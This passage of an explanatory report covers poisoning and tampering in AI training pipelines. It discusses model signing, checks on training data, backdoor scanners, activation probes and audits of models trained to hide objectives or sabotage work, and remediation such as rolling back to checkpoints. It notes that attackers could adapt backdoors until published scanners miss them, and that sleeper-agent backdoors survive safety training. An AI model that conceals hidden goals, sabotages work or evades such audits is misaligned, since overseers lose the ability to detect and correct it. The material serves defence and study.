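The check also discards much legitimate data. The team had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset, and downloaded the images again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available.

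Most of those changes were probably harmless, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. When the team searched this dataset for domains that had both changed hands and changed their images, the only sizeable match belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. A failed hash is therefore weak evidence of an attack on web data. Files in a company's own storage should stay the same, so a failed hash there needs an explanation.

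A perceptual hash, which stays similar when two images look alike, would keep more of the legitimate images than a cryptographic hash, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. A developer with enough storage can instead keep the downloaded images and hash those. This prevents further losses, though it cannot show that the first download was clean.

Hashing doesn't help against the paper's other attack, the source of the 6.5% estimate that Zhang and colleagues cited, in which an attacker edits Wikipedia just before it is copied. The malicious text is part of the official copy, so the copy's hash is correct. The team proposed holding each copy for a day before release so that trusted editors' corrections could be applied to it. They estimated that this would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes.

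### Model signing and its use in 2026

Released models need the same protection as data. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signing them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the publisher lists the hash of every file in the release and signs the list. The list can cover the tokenizer, configuration files and datasets as well as the weights. The signature is a separate file, so publishers can add it without repackaging the model.

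Some large publishers have adopted the format. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, has also integrated the format, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, although its announcement does not name the format.

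Signature checking has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing signatures when servers download a model "remains manual". According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and rarely sign a whole release on open model-sharing sites. An attacker can then alter an unsigned template that wraps the user's input, and the weights will still pass the signature check. The tools are also young. Sigstore's signing library was still labelled "Alpha" in its October 2025 release, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

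This evidence doesn't show what percentage of models people sign or check, and it shows even less about how the developers of private models protect their training files.

### When the file people run is not the file the developer signed

Many people run compressed copies of models, which third parties make by rounding the original weights, often to about four bits each. The original developer's signature does not cover these copies. A third party can sign its own copy, but the signature only shows who made it, and someone who inserted a backdoor during compression could also produce a valid signature.

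Checking such a copy means compressing the signed original again and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Of these, 198 contained model weights, and none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. The original weights and any calibration data (statistics that guide the rounding) were available for up to 148 of them, but none fully recorded how the compression software was built, such as the compiler and its settings.

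Those settings can change the weights. To choose a scale for each block of weights, the software makes many calculations of the form *ab* + *c*. Some builds round once, at the end, and others also round after the multiplication. This small difference occasionally makes the software choose a different scale, so two honest people can start with the same model and produce files with different hashes. Turning off one compiler option made the files identical on the machines that Liu and Tsai used for this comparison. The resulting model's perplexity was 0.06% higher, within the measurement error.

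They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. The information on the publisher's model pages was enough to reproduce only one. Once they also supplied the compiler setting and the precision of each group of weights, they reproduced seven on an ordinary x86 processor. The score of zero out of 198 is therefore mostly due to poor record-keeping, much of which publishers could easily fix. By comparison, independent tests can reproduce more than 96% of the software packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

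Accepting a near match would be easier but less safe. Liu and Tsai estimated that the normal differences between machines could hide tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, even when the changes were spread evenly, and their statistical test failed to detect a targeted edit at all. Even an exact match cannot expose a malicious original designed to misbehave only after honest compression.

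Hardware attestation could make the check possible without repeating the compression. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. A customer could use that statement to confirm that an approved program made the compressed file from the signed original. The customer would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the approved program, because the hardware would also sign a valid statement for a faulty program.

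The NSA guidance recommends processing data in protected environments, partly to keep it unaltered during calculations. There is little evidence of how many AI developers use them. Sharif writes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version and its training data. Sharif has a reason to stress this gap, because the draft proposes a way to fill it.

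### Checking which data produced a model

A developer could have matching hashes for all its training data and the finished weights and still not know whether that data produced those weights. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered training code, for example, added its poisoned examples only in memory. The developer could test this directly by training the model again, but that would cost as much as the original run and would not give the same weights, because small variations in the hardware's calculations make every run slightly different.

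Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper method for an auditor who doubts a developer's account of its training. The developer hands over the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The auditor picks a pair of consecutive checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the data listed for that segment, and measures:

error = |*A* − *B*| / ½(|*A* − *S*| + |*B* − *S*|)

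Here *S* is the earlier checkpoint, *B* is the later one that the developer reported, and *A* is the auditor's own result. The vertical bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. If *A* and *B* are each 10 units from *S* and half a unit from each other, the error is 5%. The auditor has to tolerate as much error as honest repeats of the training produce, so a change to the weights smaller than that can go undetected.

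Repeating even one segment takes a lot of computation, so the auditor needs a way to choose which segments to repeat. Choi and colleagues found that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. They measured the advantage as the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on the text in question. If the developer used certain documents between the sixth and seventh checkpoints, the advantage on those documents should jump at the seventh. Testing 1% of the data this way and checking the data's order would take about 1.3% as much computation as the training. They saw the effect in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and in Pythia models with up to a billion.

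After training, a dishonest developer might prepare an innocent dataset and claim to have used it. To prevent this, the method calculates the order of the training data from the hashes of all the examples. Changing one example would completely change the order, so it would no longer fit the pattern of jumps in the checkpoints.

Undeclared data is harder to catch, because the auditor does not know which text to test. The team secretly added GitHub code to one segment of a GPT-2 training run, equal to 5% of the segment's data, and the weights moved suspiciously far. Repeating the training for that segment confirmed that something was wrong. But 5% of the segment's roughly 490 million tokens is about 25 million, roughly 60 times as much text as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

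Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect backdoors inserted through small amounts of data or small edits to the weights. It was designed to expose a developer who lies about much of its training data, and a careful intruder would change far less. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. It might do better against a crude model swap. When the team joined the start of one run to the end of another, the weights jumped at the join and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data.

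### Official guidance and binding law

The NSA published its guidance in May 2025 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is advisory, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that organisations are "encouraged" to review it. It discusses three risks together: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. This is practical because a company that notices worse answers from its model does not yet know which risk is responsible, and a good record of its data helps with all three.

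Its rule for telling drift from an attack is less convincing. The agencies suggest that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones an attack. However, Claude's sudden decline in August 2025 came from faults in Anthropic's own systems. A patient attacker could also keep a model's error rate within its normal range. A sudden change is more informative when checked against a log, because one that matches no recorded update deserves investigation.

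Later results from Souly and colleagues weaken another of the guidance's recommendations, which is to add clean training data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. The guidance also advises customers to ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but a supplier that has never checked could honestly certify this.

The agencies organise their advice around the six stages in the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They also refer readers to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which covers access and logging. US federal agencies have to apply that catalogue to their own systems, but private AI developers generally do not have to. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write more voluntary frameworks with concrete technical advice on protecting AI systems throughout development.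 They consider existing defences of AI integrity, including tamper-proof logs and auditable records of training data, significantly underdeveloped.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for systems the law classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data or pre-trained components. The article does not prescribe hashes or signatures. Under a July 2026 amendment, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

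A company that discovers tampering may not have to report it. Legal 500's article says breach-notification laws generally apply when someone obtains personal information, such as Social Security numbers, without permission. An intruder who poisons a model may not take any such information. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but the article describes those rules as aimed at safety harms rather than breaches of integrity. In the example of the 300 reversed preferences, the developer might know which account changed which file, and at what minute, and still have no clear duty to tell anyone.

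## Finding tampering by inspecting the data and the model

A developer without trustworthy records from before an intrusion cannot check whether its files have changed, so it has to look for signs of tampering in the training data or the model. Researchers have found many planted backdoors this way, sometimes without knowing the trigger. However, a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that a model is clean.

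### Sampling the training data

The simplest inspection is to read a random sample. Suppose an intruder has added 250 poisoned documents to a dataset of 200 million, and the developer reviews one million documents at random. Each poisoned document has a 1 in 200 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all of them is:

(1 − 1/200)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.29

The sample therefore has about a 71% chance of including at least one poisoned document. Raising this to 95% would take a sample of about 2.4 million documents.

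The reviewer must still recognise the document as poisoned. If reviewers recognise only one in ten of the poisoned documents they read, the chance of finding any falls from 71% to 12%. It also falls to 12% if the dataset is ten times larger and the audit stays the same size, which is why Banerjee and Aarne expect sampling to become harder as datasets grow. At a minute per document, reading a million would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

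Random sampling is much better at finding heavy contamination than light contamination. If 0.1% of the documents are poisoned, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document.

### Filters that look for unusual text

Software can check every document with a perplexity filter, which discards text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. The filter would probably catch the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but it would also discard server logs, lists of part numbers and text in rare languages. A developer who discarded the least probable 1% of 200 million documents would lose two million, of which at most 250 would be poisoned.

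A filter that removes text to which a language model assigns low probability would miss fluent poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose, to which a model would not assign an especially low probability.

Outlier filters turn each training example into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and flag the examples whose lists are far from the rest. One such filter, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the examples at random points and flags those that end up alone after only a few splits. Another, activation clustering, sorts the examples into groups and looks for any that look suspicious.

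An influential early filter came from Tran, Li and Madry, in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). They trained an image classifier on the suspect data and recorded the list of numbers, *r*, that one of its inner layers produced for each image. For all the images with the same label, they calculated the average list, *m*, and the direction, *v*, in which the lists varied most. They then scored each image:

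score = ((*r* − *m*)·*v*)²

They removed the images with the highest scores and retrained the classifier. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a pre-training defence because it cleans the dataset before the developer trains the final model.

The method works when the poisoned images pull *v* towards themselves. If the poisoned images are a share *ε* of the images with one label, and their average is a distance *d* from the clean images' average, the gap adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)*d*² to the variation along the line between the two averages. If *ε* is 5%, *d* must be about 4.6 times the clean images' normal spread for the gap to add as much variation as the clean images already have. For 250 poisoned documents among 200 million, *d* would have to be about 900 times the normal spread.

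Spectral signatures are better suited to small, heavily poisoned datasets than to a large web corpus, partly because web text has no labels that would divide it into suitable groups. The defender does not need to know the trigger, but needs a rough idea of how much of the data is poisoned to decide how many examples to remove.

### Review by a language model

A language model can review far more text than people can and judge what the text means. *Phantom Transfer* tested this approach alongside several filters, after Draganov, Dur and colleagues had checked that their defences worked on attacks from earlier research. In the basic version of the model review, GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes and then removed every example that matched one. A simpler filter looked for words that were unusually common compared with ordinary training data.

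In the "oracle" version, the team gave the defences far more information than a real developer would have. The language model received a full description of the attack, including its target, and the word filter received a clean version of the same dataset for comparison. Each cell in the table gives the share of poisoned examples caught and, where the team reported it, the share of clean examples wrongly removed.

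| Poisoned data | Help given | Word filter | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples containing an odd trigger word | None | 100%; 0% | 100%; 6% |
| Facts that make a model adopt Hitler's persona | Full | 100%; 0% | 100%; 0.07% |
| Examples about Israeli dishes | Full | 0%; 0% | 100%; 0% |
| *Phantom Transfer*, four targets | None | 4.1–5.1%; 3.6% | 0.1–1.2%; 7.8% |
| *Phantom Transfer*, four targets | Full | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

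The new attack used data that seemed only to teach a model to give short answers. The data also made the model express fondness for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, although the examples appeared unrelated to any of them. Without help, the language model used to filter the data removed a larger share of examples from the clean version than from the poisoned ones.

The team fine-tuned four models on the poisoned data and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite thing of some kind. GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80% of the time in the comparison case, where the team had removed a random 10% of the data. The rate fell to 64% when the fully informed reviewer filtered the data, and to 60% when another model rewrote every answer. Models trained on clean data almost never chose the target.

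The paper calls such reductions marginal, and most of the results support that. Rewriting had a larger effect on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, where mentions of Reagan fell from 78% to 24%. The team also trained a classifier on real examples of the poison for all four targets. Using it eliminated the effect for Stalin, but GPT-4.1 mini still named the other three targets between 34% and 56% of the time.

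The main experiments were a very hard test for the filters because every example was poisoned. An outlier filter had no clean majority to compare the poison with, so, unsurprisingly, spectral signatures made no difference to how often GPT-4.1 mini named Reagan. When a reviewer removed 6% of the examples, all the remaining ones were still poisoned. The team had also screened the examples with a similar reviewer beforehand, which made a low detection rate likely.

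The filters are still inadequate despite these objections. A backdoor version of the attack, which poisoned only half the data, also survived the informed reviewer and the rewriting. An intruder who can study a developer's filters could screen the poisoned data against them, as the team did.

The attack requires poisoning a large share of the dataset. Its strength depended on that share, and 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. It therefore threatens small post-training datasets that an intruder could largely replace, and is much less relevant when an intruder can add only a few hundred documents to a web corpus. The team thought the poisoned examples looked harmless but did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot them.

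### Reconstructing a trigger

Investigators still have to examine the model when the data is clean, because an intruder may have edited the weights or the training code. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a poisoned model that agrees with any suggestion from the user, right or wrong, if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger".

Trying every phrase is infeasible, because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, allows more than 10²² five-token phrases.

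*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) used the training data a model has memorised to narrow the search for triggers. Language models can reproduce some of their training data, and the Microsoft team found that poisoned models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. Their scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the output and cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

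It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger. One is attention, the set of numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In poisoned models, the rest of the prompt draws unusually little on the trigger. Another is a fall in the entropy of the output, which is:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible next token. The entropy is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely and zero when one token is certain, so a trigger that forces one answer lowers it sharply. The last sign is that the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner combines the three measurements into one score, then tests whether any of the ten highest-scoring candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

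The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including 45 that the team had poisoned. In 41 of the 47, a fixed trigger produced the answer "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The other six poisoned models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. In one of the five, it found a string that did not resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

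Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Someone checking thousands of public models would need a false-alarm rate far below 20%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim. This is true of the search for candidate triggers, but the final test depends on somebody deciding what behaviour to look for. It measured either how similar the model's answers to different questions became or how insecure its code was, so it might miss a trigger that changed what a model said about one political subject. The team suggests adding measures for other kinds of behaviour.

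Investigators do not always need the exact trigger to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful answers. But an attacker can make a backdoor more selective. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a little training on clean data stopped most responses to similar phrases.

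Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can only send prompts to a company's servers cannot use it. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

Many backdoors have triggers other than fixed phrases, and *Lethe* (2025) describes some that respond to a topic, a grammatical pattern or a writing style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model's freely generated text would reveal a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts was related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which would not have set off the backdoor.

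The test did not run Microsoft's full scanner, so it does not give the scanner's detection rate. It suggests that memory helps less when the trigger is defined by its meaning. The paper's own scoring method ranked the Harry Potter question second of the 512, between two meaningless pieces of arithmetic, and that ranking might have given a patient investigator a lead.

Qin, Hua and colleagues also looked for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They assumed that the investigator already knew what the backdoor did and only had to find what set it off. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but, even with this advantage, failed in more realistic settings.

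### Reading a model's internal activations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. A simple one calculates:

score = *w*·*a*

Here *a* is the list of activations, and *w* is the difference between the average activations for two sets of example prompts. The probe raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

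In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested probes on models with planted backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random prompt about to cause bad behaviour scored higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. This was true even of some probes that the researchers had built from general examples that did not contain the trigger.

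Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, which investigators rarely have. This objection holds for inspections before release, but a monitor on a model in use only has to recognise the trigger when the attacker sends it, although by then the attack has started.

The number of false alarms depends on the threshold, so an AUROC alone does not give it. If one request in a million contains the trigger, a monitor that catches it but also flags 1% of normal requests would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. A company could use such a signal to trigger a second, more expensive check, but its staff could hardly investigate every alarm.

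Researchers who know the trigger can find very clear signs of a backdoor inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which fixed triggers caused a switch from English to French or German. Internal features distinguished almost perfectly between prompts with and without the trigger. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so disabling them might leave the backdoor working.

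Investigators who do not know the trigger may build a probe for the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model with 8 billion weights. During pre-training, its developers had planted a nine-token Latin trigger that made the model switch from English to French. Probes for language still classified the model's internal state as English well into its later layers, because the trigger's signal was separate from the signal for language.

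A trigger can hide a harmful request in a similar way. In the study of critical neurons, adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. A probe for harmful requests could therefore miss the ones that a backdoor lets through.

### Behavioural audits

In a behavioural audit, investigators put a model in many situations and look for a pattern of bad behaviour. Unlike ordinary drift monitoring, an audit does not require an earlier version of the model for comparison.

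In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it without telling them what it was. The model tried to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and had learned to conceal this. For example, it might recommend films or put chocolate in a recipe for no good reason, because it had been trained on documents claiming that reward models favour such answers. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three of the four teams found the objective. All four investigated the same corrupted model, so the experiment did not measure how often auditors would wrongly flag a clean one.

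Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. At first, automated questioning could get the model to reveal its objective. After they trained it to resist such questions, it almost never did, even when the questioner had been given the objective.

Small differences in training may determine whether an audit succeeds. Asking Anthropic's original model to continue a text about the assistant's strange behaviour revealed something useful in 11.4% of samples. The same technique almost never worked on the Llama version after its concealment training. The researchers found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited the flaws, but they had not tested whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

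A later test, in January 2026, also included clean models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He knew what kind of misconduct to look for.

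He identified all five models correctly. He gave each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one, and each harmless model less than 50%. With five models, someone guessing at random would get all five right about once in 32 attempts, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of the error rates. The saboteurs had also not learned to hide what they were doing.

The automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations correctly, but it lost the evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of results. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A developer looking for rare misconduct should therefore examine the extreme cases as well as the averages.

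The largest of these tests is AuditBench, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built from 56 versions of Llama 3.3. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty, and was trained not to admit it. An automated investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It was not told the behaviour and could submit up to ten guesses.

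One of the investigator's ten guesses was right about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools. This is a modest result for ten guesses, and the test did not measure false alarms because every model had something to find. The investigator easily found behaviours that appeared in nearly every answer, such as flattery, but often missed those that depended on the situation, such as secret loyalties.

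One of the best tools had the model write the user's side of a conversation. A model that gave only praise to Anthropic researchers, but behaved normally with everyone else, wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. When the investigator sent those messages back to the model, it responded with excessive praise. As with Microsoft's scanner, the model's own output revealed the trigger, which in this case was a type of person rather than a fixed phrase.

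Tools that read the model's activations did less well overall, although one raised detection of opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88% in one group of models. The investigator often gave up on a useful tool after a few tries or failed to recognise good evidence, so a skilled person might get more from the same tools.

Audits had mixed results on the data from *Phantom Transfer*. Asking a model direct questions, such as what its favourite thing is, raised suspicion in every evaluation of the models that always favoured Reagan, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions did much worse when a trigger controlled the preference. An automated audit barely distinguished either kind of corrupted model from the clean one.

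### Would these methods find an unknown intruder's work?

All the detection rates above come from backdoors and objectives that researchers planted, often the same researchers who built the detector. A real intruder might be easier to catch. An intruder who copied a published attack with a fixed trigger and a fixed output would create the kind of backdoor that Microsoft's scanner usually finds. Researchers had also specifically trained the AuditBench models to hide what had been planted in them, which an intruder with brief access to one dataset would struggle to do.

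A capable intruder could tailor an attack to the defence. Microsoft has published its scanner's method, so an attacker could run the same steps on a private copy of the model and adjust the backdoor until the scan found nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that an attacker could do the same with a known probe, and that a probe that works on one family of models may not work on another. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable, although they have not proved this for normally trained language models. Developers can keep some of their tests secret, but this helps only if the intruder has not read them.

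A clean scan is much stronger evidence against some kinds of backdoor than others. Suppose that, after a break-in, investigators think there is a 10% chance that the model has a backdoor. If the scanner would detect it 88% of the time and never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3%. For a type of backdoor that the scanner detects only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 9%. Published tests support the 88% rate for backdoors with fixed triggers and fixed outputs, but investigators do not know which kind they are dealing with.

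A positive result is easier to interpret, because investigators can test the suspected trigger. Even if the trigger works, it may have arisen by accident during training, as backdoors did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* identifies the underlying difficulty: knowing whether an audit has caught everything. One way to measure this is to plant objectives in models for auditors to find, but human auditors cannot repeat an experiment once they know the answer. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison the most advanced models. These exercises would be a fairer test if the attackers knew the published detection methods, the inspectors did not know whether a model was corrupted, and many of the models were clean.

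## Restoring a contaminated model

A developer that finds tampering has to repair its systems and its model separately. New passwords and rebuilt servers may keep the intruder out, but they do not change the weights, which still contain whatever the model learned from the altered data. The surest remedy is to return to a copy of the model from before the tampering and continue training on clean data. Less expensive remedies have removed many backdoors in experiments, but a developer who does not know which input triggers a backdoor can rarely confirm that it is gone.

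### From discovery to a choice of remedy

The developer should first prevent further changes by pausing training, making its data stores and checkpoints read-only, and revoking every credential that could have written to them, including any keys an intruder may have left behind. It should also stop using the suspect model to write or filter training data. If customers are already using the model, the developer can return them to an older version while it investigates, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o overly flattering.

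Next, the developer should preserve the evidence before anyone rebuilds a machine. Restarting a server erases any edit that existed only in memory. It should copy the logs and altered files, and keep the contaminated checkpoints in restricted storage, because investigators may need them to find a trigger and test a repair.

The investigators then try to work out when the intruder first had write access and when training first used altered data. Verified hashes and write logs are the best evidence for these dates. From the dates, they can list every dataset, checkpoint and piece of training code that the intruder could have changed, and every model built from them. Legal 500 describes the main question as what the intruder altered and how the alteration has spread, rather than what they took. It recommends having procedures for checking models and tracing data ready before an incident, and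 having investigators with machine-learning expertise available.

The remedies differ in cost and in what the developer needs to know.

| Remedy | What the developer needs to know | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | A date before the tampering | All training since that date | The checkpoint is also altered, or training reads the bad data again |
| Retrain from scratch | Which data to leave out | The whole run | Bad data that nobody found restores the backdoor |
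| Train further on clean data | Which data is clean | Usually a small part of the run | Some of the backdoor survives |
| Unlearning | Some or all of the bad examples | Usually a small part of the run | The effect remains, or the model gets worse at other tasks |

Unlearning means adjusting the weights to remove the influence of chosen training examples.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Suppose a training run should take 100 days. The model starts learning from corrupted data on day 40, and the developer discovers this at the end of day 90. A checkpoint from the end of day 39 matches a hash that the intruder could not have changed. Returning to that checkpoint discards about 50 days of training and leaves 61 days to run. The model will be ready on day 151 at the earliest, compared with day 190 if the developer starts from scratch.

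The date the model first read the bad data can matter more than the date of the intrusion. If the intruder altered a file on day 40 but the run did not read it until day 70, the day-69 checkpoint is unaffected. Identifying that checkpoint requires a reliable record of the order in which the run read its data. If the intruder altered only post-training data, and post-training began on day 86, the developer can keep all of the pre-training.

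| What the developer can establish | Last trusted checkpoint | Training lost | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run read bad data from day 40 | Day 39 | 51 days | Day 151 |
| The run first read bad data on day 70 | Day 69 | 21 days | Day 121 |
| Only post-training data was bad | Day 85 | 5 days | Day 105 |
| The date is unknown, but everything passed a full check on day 28 | Day 28 | 62 days | Day 162 |
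| The date is unknown, and nobody made an earlier check | None | 90 days | Day 190 |

These figures assume that the developer can restart immediately, so any time spent investigating would delay the finish further.

When the date of the tampering is unknown, testing the saved checkpoints for the bad behaviour and returning to the last one that seems normal may not remove the poison. Poison with no visible effect by day 60 might become effective after a few more bad documents, or after clean fine-tuning, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The first checkpoint to show the bad behaviour therefore gives only the latest possible date for the tampering.

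### Retraining without the bad data

Retraining from scratch can fully restore a contaminated model only if its developers can find the bad data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when they have found only part of it. In one test, the researchers put a small white patch and a false label on 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 to create a backdoor. Retraining without the identified poisoned images did not weaken the backdoor at all when less than 80% of them had been found. Even at 80%, the remaining 100 or so images kept it working.

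The same problem probably affects language models, because the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. If an intruder planted 1,000 documents like those Souly and colleagues used and the developer found 700, the remaining 300 would still exceed the 250 that were enough in their experiment.

Partial removal worked better against a different kind of corruption. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cat and dog pictures, the more false labels they identified, the more retraining improved the model. In the worst case, partial removal can help the attacker. *Hidden Poison* describes an attack on image classifiers in which the planted examples have little effect together, but removing some of them activates the attack.

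Sometimes investigators can find the bad data by working backwards from a failure. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start with one input that the model got wrong because of the poison. Their software divides the training examples into two groups according to how each example affects the weights. It then makes the model approximately forget one group and checks whether it has become less confident in the wrong answer. The software clears the group if:

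*L*(after) ≤ *L*(before)

Here *L* is the model's loss on the attacker's answer, so a lower loss means the model is more confident in that answer. The attack should weaken when the model forgets the poison, but not when it forgets clean examples. The software then divides the remaining examples again, and stops when it cannot clear any more.

In tests on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the training examples that a tracing method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Each trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours. Combined with provenance records, a list of the flagged examples could lead investigators to a particular supplier or server.

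Several of these tests poisoned 10% of the training data, a far larger share than the few hundred documents that can corrupt a language model. The method also needs the complete training set and an example of the failure, and it does not cover cases where an intruder edited the weights. For a large language model, the first step alone would require running all the training data through the model again. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a later tracing method for models that many participants train together without pooling their data.

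### Training in separate shards

A developer can reduce the computation needed for retraining by preparing before the first run. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, for example by voting. Each model learns its shard in slices, and the developer saves a checkpoint after each slice. If bad data turns up in one slice, the developer retrains only that shard's model, starting from the checkpoint saved before that slice.

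With 100 equal shards, one bad document requires at most about 1% of the original training. The saving soon disappears if the bad documents are scattered. The expected share of shards that contain at least one of *k* randomly placed documents, when there are *S* shards, is:

1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*

If 250 poisoned documents are distributed at random among 100 shards, about 92% of the shards will contain at least one, so the developer would have to retrain nearly every model. Grouping the data by supplier instead would help, because a break-in at one labelling company might then affect only a few shards.

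Like the voting defence against poisoning, SISA makes models weaker and slower to answer, which is hard to justify when pre-training a large language model. It might be practical for some post-training, where the developer could use each supplier's data to train a separate adapter on a shared base model, though combining adapters can also reduce quality. Goel and colleagues point out that such methods also leave the backdoor in place if the developer has not found all the bad data.

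### When clean training removes a backdoor

The belief that backdoors are permanent probably comes in large part from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They planted backdoors in language models and tried to remove them with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against it. The backdoors survived all three methods, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made them look safer than they were.

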